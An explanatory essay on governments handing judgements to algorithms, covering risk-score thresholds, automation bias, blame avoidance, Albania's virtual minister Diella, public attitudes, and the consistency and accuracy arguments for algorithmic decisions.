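# Handing moral and judicial judgement to algorithms in public administration: presumed objectivity, official deference and citizen deliberation

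## Judgement, rules and scores in public administration

In public administration, an algorithmic tool is any program that produces or recommends a decision about a person. Governments use such tools to calculate benefits, to pick out families or claimants for investigation, to direct police work, and to advise judges on bail and sentencing. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, trace the practice to the decades after the Second World War, when the RAND Corporation, a think tank that began by doing research for the US Air Force, took its quantitative methods into American city governments. Since then, they say, the tools have changed mainly in becoming more common and more closely involved in decisions that coerce people or hand out money.

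Judges, police officers, social workers and benefits staff apply general policy to particular people. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes the conflicting demands on them. They must treat everyone alike, which calls for fixed rules, but they must also respond to the case in front of them, which calls for discretion, the legal freedom to decide a case on its own facts. Two officers will apply the rule "Benefit stops when savings pass a fixed sum" identically. "Benefit stops when the claimant no longer reasonably needs it" lets them consider circumstances, but it also allows prejudice and whim to affect the decision. People argued over how to combine rules and discretion long before anyone proposed handing part of the work to a computer.

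### Kinds of tool

The simplest tools follow written rules. A programmer turns a statute or policy into instructions, such as reducing a payment by a set amount if income exceeds a threshold, and the program applies them to every file. It does not learn from past cases. Its errors arise either because the programmer mistranslated the law or because the records are false.

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or wrongly claim a benefit. Developers train a model on past cases with known outcomes to find patterns that link the recorded facts to the outcome, and the model then scores each new person. For example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and child welfare staff see the estimate when they decide which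 reports to investigate. Some American judges also consult risk scores when they decide on bail.

The newest tools are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, which can turn a case file into a summary, a recommendation or a draft ruling. Nevada's employment agency has bought one from Google for appeals over unemployment benefit. According to *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (The Nevada Independent, March 2026), the tool processes the material from an appeal hearing, checks it against state law and produces a ruling that a state employee, the referee, must sign. Officials said this takes five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a person, although the human check adds ten to thirty minutes. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents.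 The agency's director said both faults had since been fixed.

What counts as an automated decision system is disputed. A New York City task force on automated decisions spent its first months unable to agree on a definition, and Levy and colleagues report that its members debated whether an Excel spreadsheet qualified. Canada defines the category by what a system does. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from fixed rules to advanced AI, including systems that only show an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary. Including summaries makes sense, because an officer who reads only the summary bases the decision on the facts it contains.

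### Advice, default and binding result

The same tool's result can serve as advice, a default or a binding decision. As advice, it is one item in the file, and the official decides independently. As a default, it takes effect unless the official departs from it, which is called an override. If the result is binding, the official handling the case cannot change it. Australia's government has used an aged care assessment tool to produce binding results.

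Much of the law aims at the binding kind. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green surveyed 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight and found that 20 of them restrict solely automated decisions in a similar way. He also points out that, if these laws are read literally, almost any human involvement exempts a decision from the restrictions.

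A tool's legal status can differ from how officials use it. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) describes the appeals tool as an assistant and gives referees "complete decision-making authority". But a referee who starts from a finished ruling needs a reason to reject it, and writing another one takes longer than signing, so in practice the tool's ruling looks more like a default than advice. Skip Daly, a state senator who opposes the project, told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

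Staffing has a similar effect. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has said that cuts make keeping a human in the AI loop ‘untenable’ (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs have said that AI will not replace the people who process claims, but a member of Congress said that some employees were getting incorrect information from the tools (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). The processors can protect veterans from those errors only if they have time to look for them.

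### What an official does in deciding a case

Suppose a benefits officer suspects that a claimant has an undeclared job. The officer must first establish the facts, or at least estimate how likely the claim is to be wrong. The officer must then weigh the harms of error, since stopping an honest claimant's money may leave her unable to pay the rent, and continuing to pay a dishonest one wastes public funds. Finally, the officer must apply the rule to this person, whose job may have lasted a week, or who may qualify for a hardship exception.

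A risk score estimates the probability that a claim is wrong, at 0.7 for example, and appears to leave the rest of the decision to the officer. But the estimate has no consequences until somebody sets a threshold above which the authority acts, and setting it means weighing wrongly flagged claims against missed ones.

Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is wrong, $C_1$ the loss from acting wrongly (stopping an honest claimant's payment), and $C_2$ the loss from wrongly failing to act (paying a claim that should have been stopped). Assume for now that correct decisions cause no loss.

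- If the authority acts, it is mistaken with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)C_1$.
- If it does not act, it is mistaken with probability $p$, so the expected cost is $pC_2$.

Acting is the cheaper course when $(1-p)C_1 < pC_2$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

This is a case of a general principle that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out for computer classification, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 0.5. If acting wrongly is four times worse, the threshold is 0.8. If wrongly failing to act is four times worse, it is 0.2, the figure that *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) gives for a medical example in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

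Suppose 100 claimants all score 0.7 and the score is accurate, so that 70 of the claims are wrong and 30 are sound. Stopping all the payments would harm 30 honest people, while stopping none would let 70 wrong claims through. If the two errors are equally bad, the authority should stop the payments. If wrongly stopping a payment is four times as bad as letting a wrong claim through, the 30 wrongly stopped payments count as 120 against 70, and the authority should keep paying. The right decision changes even though the claimants, the records and the score are the same.

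Data cannot settle which ratio is right. Better records might move the estimate from 0.7 to 0.72, and a follow-up study might usefully show how many of the 30 fell behind on their rent. The authority would still have to decide how much an honest person's arrears should count against a sum of public money. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, calls thresholds "value-laden" for this reason.

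Even deciding which harms to count involves a judgement. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives a fuller formula that also assigns values to correct decisions. In its bail example, detention counts as a harm to everyone detained, including people who would have gone on to commit a crime. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, the threshold is 50%. With the same two-to-one ratio, where a missed crime is twice as bad as a needless detention, the simple formula gives a threshold of one third, because it doesn't count detention as a harm when the prediction was correct.

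There are also objections to using expected cost to set a threshold. Long regards it as just one view of how to act under uncertainty. Needless detention arguably violates a right, and it is unclear how, or whether, rights should be balanced against risks to other people. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that the same error may harm one person far more than another, in which case a single threshold for everybody may be wrong. These are good reasons to distrust any particular threshold, but an authority that acts on scores has to use one, whether or not anyone has defended it.

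Harms also arise earlier, when developers choose what to predict. Santa Clara County in California has a tool for deciding which homeless people should get permanent housing first. It predicts who will cost public services the most in the coming year. Its creators called it "fair" and "objective". Levy and colleagues reply that ranking people by cost is an ethical decision, perhaps a justifiable one, since high cost may go with high need. But it could give lower priority to young people who cost little now and may suffer more over the long run.

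In the other kinds of tool, the weighing of errors is less visible. A rule-based program that stops payment at any mismatch between two databases also has a threshold, which is the probability that a mismatch means a wrong claim, and possibly nobody has ever measured it. Nevada's contract with Google required the tool's rulings to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. A single accuracy figure like this counts a wrongful denial and a wrongful award as one error each, which amounts to setting $C_1$ equal to $C_2$.

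Applying the rule to the person is the task that scores affect least and that language models come closest to performing. But *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare, found that language models on their own do not replicate how caseworkers reach decisions. Caseworkers review a case repeatedly and discuss it with colleagues and supervisors under the regulations.

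### Deference and its failures

Deference means following a tool's result because the tool gave it. Officials may defer out of trust, habit, legal duty or fear of blame. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that officials may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. If the tool is right more often than the official, deferring to it will usually produce fewer errors, so deference is not in itself a mistake.

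Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers usually also include cases where a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but says that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with the opposite error, "algorithm aversion", in which people reject advice they should follow. A low override rate therefore proves little by itself, because the tool could be good or officials could be inattentive.

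Selective adherence is following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype or an existing belief. If a tool flags two claimants whose files are identical except that one is an immigrant, an officer with automation bias accepts both flags despite evidence against them. An officer who adheres selectively accepts the flag on the immigrant and double-checks the other. Researchers test for automation bias by pairing the advice with contrary evidence and seeing whether people still follow it, and for selective adherence by keeping the advice fixed and changing the person it concerns.

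### Where citizens can take part

Citizen deliberation is public reasoning by citizens about what rules should bind them, whether in forums, consultations, councils or elections. It can affect an algorithmic tool when a legislature or agency makes the underlying rule, when somebody designs the tool, and when a person contests a decision.

Agencies can easily consult the public about general goals but forget to involve it in designing the algorithm. In 2017 Boston's public schools offered a $15,000 prize for an algorithm to redraw bus routes and school start times, partly because the existing times disadvantaged poorer and minority families. The district asked the public what it wanted from buses and start times in general. The winning team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met the district's goals, but the plan caused such anger that the district dropped part of it. Levy and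 colleagues report one explanation, which is that families had almost no contact with the model itself, little information about its trade-offs and no chance to adjust it. When an American agency buys a tool from a company, the public may have no say in the design at all, because procurement is often exempt from the public involvement procedures that apply to policy decisions.

The last stage is contesting a decision, and the burden of doing so falls on the individual. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey let people request human review of an automated decision, but only after it is made, and many people lack the knowledge or means to ask. Nevada's tool is used at this stage, to draft rulings on appeals. The agency does not ask claimants for consent, and according to a critical opinion article in The Nevada Independent, they cannot opt out and may not know the tool is involved.

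Views on what governments should do fall roughly into three camps. Some people would let tested tools decide. They argue that officials are inconsistent and often prejudiced, and that a rule whose errors anyone can measure treats people more equally. Others would leave judgement to people, because they see weighing harms and hearing out an individual as moral tasks that somebody should have to answer for in person. A third group, which includes most of the legislators who have acted so far, would use the tools under human oversight and expects officials who can override the program to catch its errors.

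## Why governments treat algorithms as impartial and expert

Presumed objectivity is the belief, held before any test, that a tool is neutral because it is a machine or uses numbers. Critics often attribute this belief to governments, but a government may also call a tool neutral because the claim is useful, whatever its officials privately think. Some reasons for adopting a tool depend on officials believing it is neutral, while others require only that outsiders believe it.

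### Numbers in place of trust

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that agencies adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". An agency that people trust can cite its experts' judgement, but a weaker one facing hostile legislators, courts or rival agencies needs a justification that doesn't depend on who gives it, and a calculation seems to provide one.

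One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From 1936 a federal law required the expected benefits of its flood control projects to exceed the costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies that stood to lose from the projects attacked the Corps's figures, and under that pressure federal agencies developed increasingly uniform rules about what to count. French state engineers were at least as good at mathematics, but they belonged to a secure elite, and Porter found that they kept more room for judgement in using their calculations. British actuaries told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed formula could replace an experienced actuary in judging whether an insurance company was sound. Porter attributes rigid rules to a profession's need to defend itself against outsiders, since skill with numbers doesn't explain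 who adopts them.

A few historical cases can't show how often distrust is the cause. The Corps's rules also differed from many modern tools in that opponents of a dam could obtain the figures and redo the sums. Outsiders often can't do this with a risk score whose model a company keeps secret, so they have to trust the developer instead of the official.

### Deciding without regard to persons

Another cause is the ideal of impersonal administration, which is much older than computers. Max Weber, the German sociologist who wrote the classic early twentieth-century account of bureaucracy, held that a proper bureaucracy decides "without regard for persons". The official applies the rule and ignores friendship, dislike and the applicant's rank. This was an improvement on administration by favour, and many people still mean something like it when they call a decision fair. Chugunova and Luhan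 (2024) quote Weber's phrase in *Ruled by robots* to explain why people might see automated decisions as procedurally fair. The Australian department responsible for aged care has defended its assessment tool with a related argument about equity.

A program fits Weber's description better than any clerk could, because it has no personal ties that might lead it to favour someone. But impartiality requires more than applying the same rule to everyone. A rule that cuts benefit after every missed appointment treats a claimant who was in hospital the same as one who overslept.

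Somebody chose the rule that an algorithm applies, and automation makes that choice harder to notice. The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how this happens in a 2002 article on student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. They began with what political scientists call street-level bureaucracy, in which the officials who meet the public have discretion. For example, a police officer who stops a speeding driver can issue a fine or a warning. In the next stage, screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases but enter them into a computer that structures the decision. In system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles nearly the whole case. A roadside camera photographs the number plate, and a central system identifies the owner and sends the fine.

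Bovens and Zouridis argued that in the last stage discretion passes to the people who design the system, who must settle whatever the statute left vague. An applicant who meets no official sees no one exercising judgement, and neither do the remaining staff, who mostly answer questions and process objections, so it is easy to conclude that the decision involved no judgement. For the same reason, Bovens and Zouridis thought that legislatures and courts should supervise system designers more closely.

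### Avoiding blame

Officials may hand decisions to a rule even if they don't think the rule is better. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) catalogues the ways officials try to avoid blame, including delegating decisions to another body and replacing discretion with fixed procedures. Officials can do both by buying an algorithmic tool from a company.

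The wish to avoid blame can make deference rational for an official even when it leads to more wrong decisions. Suppose a caseworker disagrees with a tool in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them. Overriding the tool every time would produce 40 errors, and following it would produce 60, but she could blame the tool for the errors made by following it. If she would be blamed more than one and a half times as much for an error of her own as for one made with the tool, following the tool is safer for her, though 20 more people get the wrong decision. She doesn't need to believe that the tool is impartial or even accurate. Judges face similar incentives, and there is evidence that algorithmic recommendations lower their exposure to blame.

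Politicians can blame an algorithm when a decision goes wrong, but this doesn't always protect the officials under them. After the British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades. Nearly 40% of A-level results were lower than teachers had estimated, and ministers abandoned the algorithm within days. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. The head of the regulator resigned and the education department's most senior civil servant lost his post, while the education secretary kept his.

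### Cost, staffing and vendors' claims

The most obvious reason to buy a tool is to save work, as Nevada's appeals tool was meant to do, and an agency that has lost staff may feel it has no alternative. When Delina Ibrahimaj, Albania's economy minister, set out plans for AI in public purchasing, she listed lower costs alongside automation and transparency, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

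Claims that an algorithm will save money tend to come with claims that it is impartial, although the two are unrelated. An agency that replaces caseworkers to save money will find it easier to tell the public that decisions are becoming fairer than that they are becoming cheaper. Sellers also have a strong incentive to describe a tool as objective, as the creators of Santa Clara County's housing tool did, and they usually know far more than the buyer about how it performs. It is uncertain how much such claims change officials' minds. An official who repeats a vendor's description may believe it, or may need to defend a contract already signed.

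### Albania's virtual minister

The case of Diella, a computer-generated character, shows all of these motives. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) launched it in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people navigate the site and obtain official documents. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of his new cabinet who would oversee public procurement, the awarding of state contracts. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

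Porter's thesis fits Albania closely. The country hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission has repeatedly named corruption in procurement as an obstacle. Courts had jailed a former president, and the mayor of Tirana was in jail on corruption charges. The government could not expect outsiders to accept its ministers' word about who deserved a contract. Rama argued that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

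The Corps of Engineers had published a method, but when Rama made his promise, sceptics pointed out that the government had given no details of human oversight or of safeguards against manipulation. He was relying purely on presumed objectivity, asking people to trust the machine because it was a machine.

Diella was called a minister, but the presidential decree that appointed Rama as prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella, Tirana Times reported. On paper, then, the virtual minister could not take the blame for anything. One Facebook user expected that it would in practice, writing that "the stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella."

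Albania's parliament met on 18 September to vote on the government's programme. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) describes a three-minute speech by the avatar, Diella, on two large screens. In answer to the obvious constitutional objection, the avatar said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", and that it had no "personal ambition or interests". Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote, which the government won with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. They said that Diella was a way of hiding corruption, without explaining how, and complained that the governing party had cancelled the debate.

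The claim about interests is true, and it is the best argument for Diella, since nobody can bribe or threaten a program. But bidders can still bribe the people who write a tender's technical specifications, set the criteria for scoring bids and maintain the databases.

The AKSHI investigation concerns people in such positions. In December 2025 Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials. By August 2026, prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by a network of investigative journalists, reports allegations of rigged tenders and of kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes. It also reports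 that the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him drop his appeals against AKSHI tenders.

At that point nobody had been indicted, and the contract for developing Diella was not among the suspect tenders, so the case doesn't show that anyone corrupted the program. But Diella's lack of personal interests could never have guaranteed clean tenders, because the agency that ran it had interests of its own. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted that the investigation was still open in September, a year after Diella became minister.

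Diella remained a chatbot. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, who knew of no public evidence that it had begun making decisions autonomously. The article mainly covers a lawsuit by Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses. Bisha says she agreed to their use for the e-Albania assistant for one year, but never for a minister. She is seeking €1 million in damages, and the government says her claim has no basis. Diella won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai in the same month as the lawsuit's first hearing.

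The government's statements in the autumn of 2026 were hard to reconcile. On 7 October the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported a promise by Ibrahimaj that AI would be used in procurement "within autumn". In November Rama told a forum in Paris that the aim was procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. About a week later, on 17 November, he presented a new model of centralised purchasing in Tirana. He said the government was now ready to begin building the new electronic system, according to the text of his speech in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*. Diella was to assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. According to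 the agency's summary, people would still make the decisions.

Fourteen months after the promise of incorruptible tenders, the government announced the start of work on the system meant to deliver them. Diella still had the title of minister, which the public broadcaster used in its report on the event, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026).

Rama also defended the existing system with statistics. He said that contracts negotiated directly, without an open competition, had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year, and that 23% of Albania's contracts had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If these figures are right, most of the improvement came from people changing laws and procedures before any AI system was in place.

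He also announced a second avatar, Gjoni. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes his hope that, once the two avatars handle the process better, people will accept that the winners and losers of tenders deserved their results. He added that losing bidders would check the record page by page. If they can, the new system will be open to checking, which the original promise was not.

### What the public thinks

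Rama was betting that people who lose will accept the result more readily if it comes from a machine. A Spanish experiment gives him some support. For *Either I win or nobody wins*, Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo surveyed 3,000 people in July 2023 and asked them to choose up to three projects for a regional budget of €23 million. They then showed each person a result and said it came from a direct vote, a vote with the arguments displayed, a transparent algorithm that took account of everyone's votes, or an opaque algorithm that picked the best option. Half saw their own choices win, and half saw them lose.

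Winning affected people's satisfaction far more than the procedure did, but among the losers, satisfaction was highest with the opaque algorithm. Perhaps losing to a machine is easier to accept than losing to neighbours, or perhaps "the optimal choice" sounded better than a count of votes. People were judging a description of an algorithm and could not check whether its choice was good.

Other research suggests that the public is less consistent. Chugunova and Luhan review studies in which people regard algorithms as more objective than human advisers, and even give them a "halo" of scientific authority, yet are especially reluctant to let them make moral decisions. They tested both attitudes in an experiment with real money. Participants earned tokens by luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (solving a puzzle from an intelligence test). The experimenters then paired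 them, and each participant chose whether a human stranger or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's earnings. An equal split and a split by effort can both be called fair, so there was no correct answer.

More than 60% of participants chose the algorithm over a human. If presumed objectivity explained this, the preference should have been stronger when the human could be biased. The researchers made bias possible by telling some of the human deciders which painting each participant preferred, so that they could favour people who shared their taste, but this made no difference to participants' choice. Participants were also slightly more satisfied with decisions made by humans, whatever the decision was. They most disliked divisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness. The algorithm, which imitated the choices of people in an earlier study, could also produce such divisions.

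The stakes were small, and taste in paintings is a milder source of prejudice than race or political party. A claimant who has met a hostile official might care much more about bias. Still, the result casts some doubt on the assumption that people choose algorithms because they think they are impartial.

Being managed by an algorithm seems to have very little effect on whether people support using algorithms in government. In a 2023 field experiment, researchers hired American workers on an online labour platform, and just over 1,500 completed all three stages. Some learned that an algorithm had assigned them to a task, and others that a member of staff had. The researchers also randomly varied whether workers got the better-paid task they wanted. Several days later, in a survey that appeared to come from a different employer, the workers said whether they supported using algorithms instead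 of officials for decisions such as parole, food stamps and police patrols.

Having an algorithmic boss made no detectable difference to participants' answers, whether it had given them the good task or the bad one. But participants whose tasks were assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. So the treatment was strong enough for people to notice, but they apparently did not connect it with how government should make decisions.

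Information had more influence. The workers' task was to rate expert comments about AI, and those who read mostly favourable ones became somewhat more supportive of its use in public policy. The effect was still measurable days later. The claims of vendors and ministers therefore matter more, since many people will hear a tool described long before they have any evidence of how it works. Before the experiment, most of the workers opposed using algorithms in these decisions, especially those to punish. They were more open to using them to help people or to serve whole groups.

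### What officials say and what they believe

Public servants don't generally share Rama's enthusiasm for AI. *AI adoption in public administration*, an experimental study of public sector managers and staff, found that both groups were mostly sceptical. They preferred AI to play a supporting role rather than make decisions or share in making them. They were most hesitant about using AI for tasks that require interpersonal skill. Managers were slightly keener to introduce AI than their staff were to accept it.

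This is good evidence that not all officials presume algorithms to be objective. It is limited, though, because the questions were about internal management, where the algorithms would affect the participants or their colleagues. People may be more cautious about a tool that manages their own workplace than about one that assesses strangers' benefit claims.

Politicians' speeches are weaker evidence of belief, because they vary with the audience. Rama offered Albanians a minister that nobody could corrupt. A year later he told the United Nations, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), that "no machine carries democratic legitimacy" and that every public decision must have behind it a human institution and a name that people can call to account. He may have changed his mind, or he may have held the second view all along and used the first to attract attention. The 2025 decree, which made him answerable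 for Diella, is consistent with both explanations.

Officials' use of an algorithm doesn't by itself show that they believe it is impartial or expert. A manager who doubts a tool may still buy it because the budget is short, and a caseworker who doubts it may still follow it because overriding it is risky. What the agency did before adopting the tool would reveal more. Officials who suspected it might be biased would have reason to test it on old cases and publish the errors, although some might avoid testing because they didn't want to know the results.

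## The case for letting algorithms judge

People who favour letting algorithms decide say that an agency testing a tool on old cases should compare its results with those of the officials who do the work now, including their mistakes. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, describe human judgement as an algorithm too, run by the brain and by the procedures of courts and agencies, and they think it is far from transparent. Since neither kind of algorithm is perfect, they ask whether the human or the digital one will do a given job better.

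*Assessing Automated Administration* (2022) lists the failings of human officials. They tire and forget, favour evidence that confirms what they already believe, and overestimate dangers that resemble a recent disaster. In groups they suppress doubts for the sake of agreement, or leave the work to each other. American judges' sentences vary systematically with the defendant's race. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi call the case for machines based on such failings the "Awful Human Argument", and consider it far too optimistic about machines when the decisions concern people. But the argument requires only that a tool improve on current practice. A program that wrongly refuses five claims in a hundred is better than an office that wrongly refuses nine, as long as it doesn't also approve more invalid ones.

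### Consistency

If two people did the same thing in the same circumstances, a court or benefits office should treat them alike. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, calls the failure to do so noise, or "unwanted variability in judgment". In The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he compares it to a lottery for disability benefits, where the outcome depends on the judge a claimant gets.

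Noise differs from bias. As Kahneman et al. (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, put it, bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability. Suppose the right sentence for a robbery is five years, and one judge gives three years while another gives seven. Their average is correct, so they have no bias as a pair, but both sentences are wrong. One standard way to add up the damage is

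$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

where noise is the standard deviation of the errors. For these two judges the total is $0^2 + 2^2 = 4$. If both judges had given seven years, the total would be $2^2 + 0^2$, which is also 4. The errors don't cancel out in practice either, because releasing one robber two years early does nothing for the one who serves two years too many.

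Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right sentence, by giving several judges the same case. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, interviewed 264 American federal judges and asked them to sentence 16 imaginary offenders. Kahneman et al., who put the number of judges at 208, report that two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average. According to UChicago News, the judges all agreed on a prison term in only three of the 16 cases. But they had just seven facts about each offender and nothing at stake, and Clancy and colleagues warned against treating the figures as precise measures of disparity in real sentences.

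A recent Polish study, *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025), largely avoids this weakness. It treats a judicial exam as a ready-made experiment. Several hundred early-career candidates had 390 minutes to sentence the same offender from a detailed case file, and their performance affected their careers. In one case, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine, according to Cambridge's Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student. In a theft case, some candidates chose to drop the proceedings or impose a fine worth six Big Macs, while others chose four months in prison.

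Experienced judges might agree with each other more than exam candidates do. Uhl suspects that judges don't notice how much they differ, because the harshest judge in a court may assume that everyone else sentences the same way.

A program that applies fixed rules or a fixed statistical model has no noise of this kind, since identical files always get identical results. Language models, however, usually generate text partly at random, so the same appeal could produce two different draft rulings unless the agency sets the model up to prevent it.

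Consistency is an argument for rules in general, whether or not a computer applies them. Clancy and colleagues carried out their survey to prepare for a commission that would write sentencing guidelines for human judges. Coglianese and Lai reply that training and supervising large numbers of officials is often expensive or ineffective, while one program can apply the same standard across a whole country.

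### Accuracy

A consistent tool could still be wrong, so its defenders also need evidence that it predicts well. The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared New York City's bail judges with a predictive model. The model was much simpler than today's language models, but the study's method still influences how researchers compare people with algorithms.

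Bail suited the comparison because the decision depends heavily on a prediction. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial or release him, and under New York law at the time, judges were to consider the risk that he wouldn't return to court. The researchers trained a model to estimate this risk from facts such as the current charge and criminal record. They then asked what would have happened if the model had decided whom to release.

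The records weren't enough to answer this directly. They showed which released defendants missed court or committed a crime, but a defendant in jail could do neither, so nobody knew how he would have behaved if released. Guessing from released people with similar records is risky, because the judge may have jailed him for a reason that isn't in the records, such as a threat he made in the courtroom. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

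Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random and that some judges were stricter than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100.

- Start with the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. The records show how all of them behaved.
- Let the model pick the ten riskiest of the 90 and treat them as jailed, which leaves 80.
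- Compare the number of offences by these 80 with the number by the strict judge's 80.

Both groups now have the same release rate, and every outcome in the comparison is known. If the model's 80 commit fewer offences, it chose the extra people to jail better than the strict judge did. But the method can only add detentions to a lenient judge's decisions, so it can't show what would happen if the model released someone the judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate that from the behaviour of similar people who had been free, then check how much the results depended on the estimate.

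In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, but the simulated reductions extended to every category of crime, including violent crime. The model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The judges' main weakness was with the most dangerous defendants. The additional people jailed by strict judges included many at lower risk, not just the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release. Sunstein's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reports that if the strictest judges had reserved their extra strictness for the riskiest defendants, they could have prevented the same amount of crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people. Sunstein attributes the problem to "Current Offense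 Bias", or giving too much weight to the latest charge, which makes a man with a long record who is arrested for something minor look safer to the judge than he is.

A judge may depart from the model because she cares about something it doesn't predict, not because she has made a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues tested some of these other aims, including preventing violence and avoiding racial inequity. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later developed a way to look for decisions that errors about risk can explain but judges' aims can't. He estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This supports the case for algorithms, but it doesn't show that judges in general predict badly.

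The gains were also simulated, so they needed testing in trials with real judges, who can ignore a score. Researchers are still improving the method of comparison. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes new techniques for the selective labels problem and says their developers tried them out on a criminal justice system.

Coglianese and Lai also cite an estimate that American regulators might find up to 600% more water pollution violators if they used machine learning to choose which factories to inspect. This use is easier to defend than use in bail decisions, because a wrong prediction wastes an inspector's day instead of putting someone in jail.

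### Correctability

Suppose a caseworker refuses immigrants more often than other claimants. If a supervisor asks why, the caseworker can give a different reason for each refusal, and may sincerely believe each one. The supervisor can't easily prove prejudice, because no two real claimants are identical in everything except nationality.

The supervisor can run the same file through a program twice, changing only the nationality. If the result changes, nationality caused it. She can repeat this with thousands of files, and the testing won't change how the program decides. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020) that such checks are possible because algorithms require much more specific choices than people usually have to make. Someone must choose which outcome to predict and which past cases to train the model on. If the agency keeps a record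 of those choices, a court can ask to see it.

Coglianese and Lai say that fixing a fault in one shared algorithm may be easier than retraining many officials. An agency could send 2,000 caseworkers on a course about prejudice and never find out whether it worked. If it changes its algorithm instead, it can rerun the old files the same day and count how many results differ.

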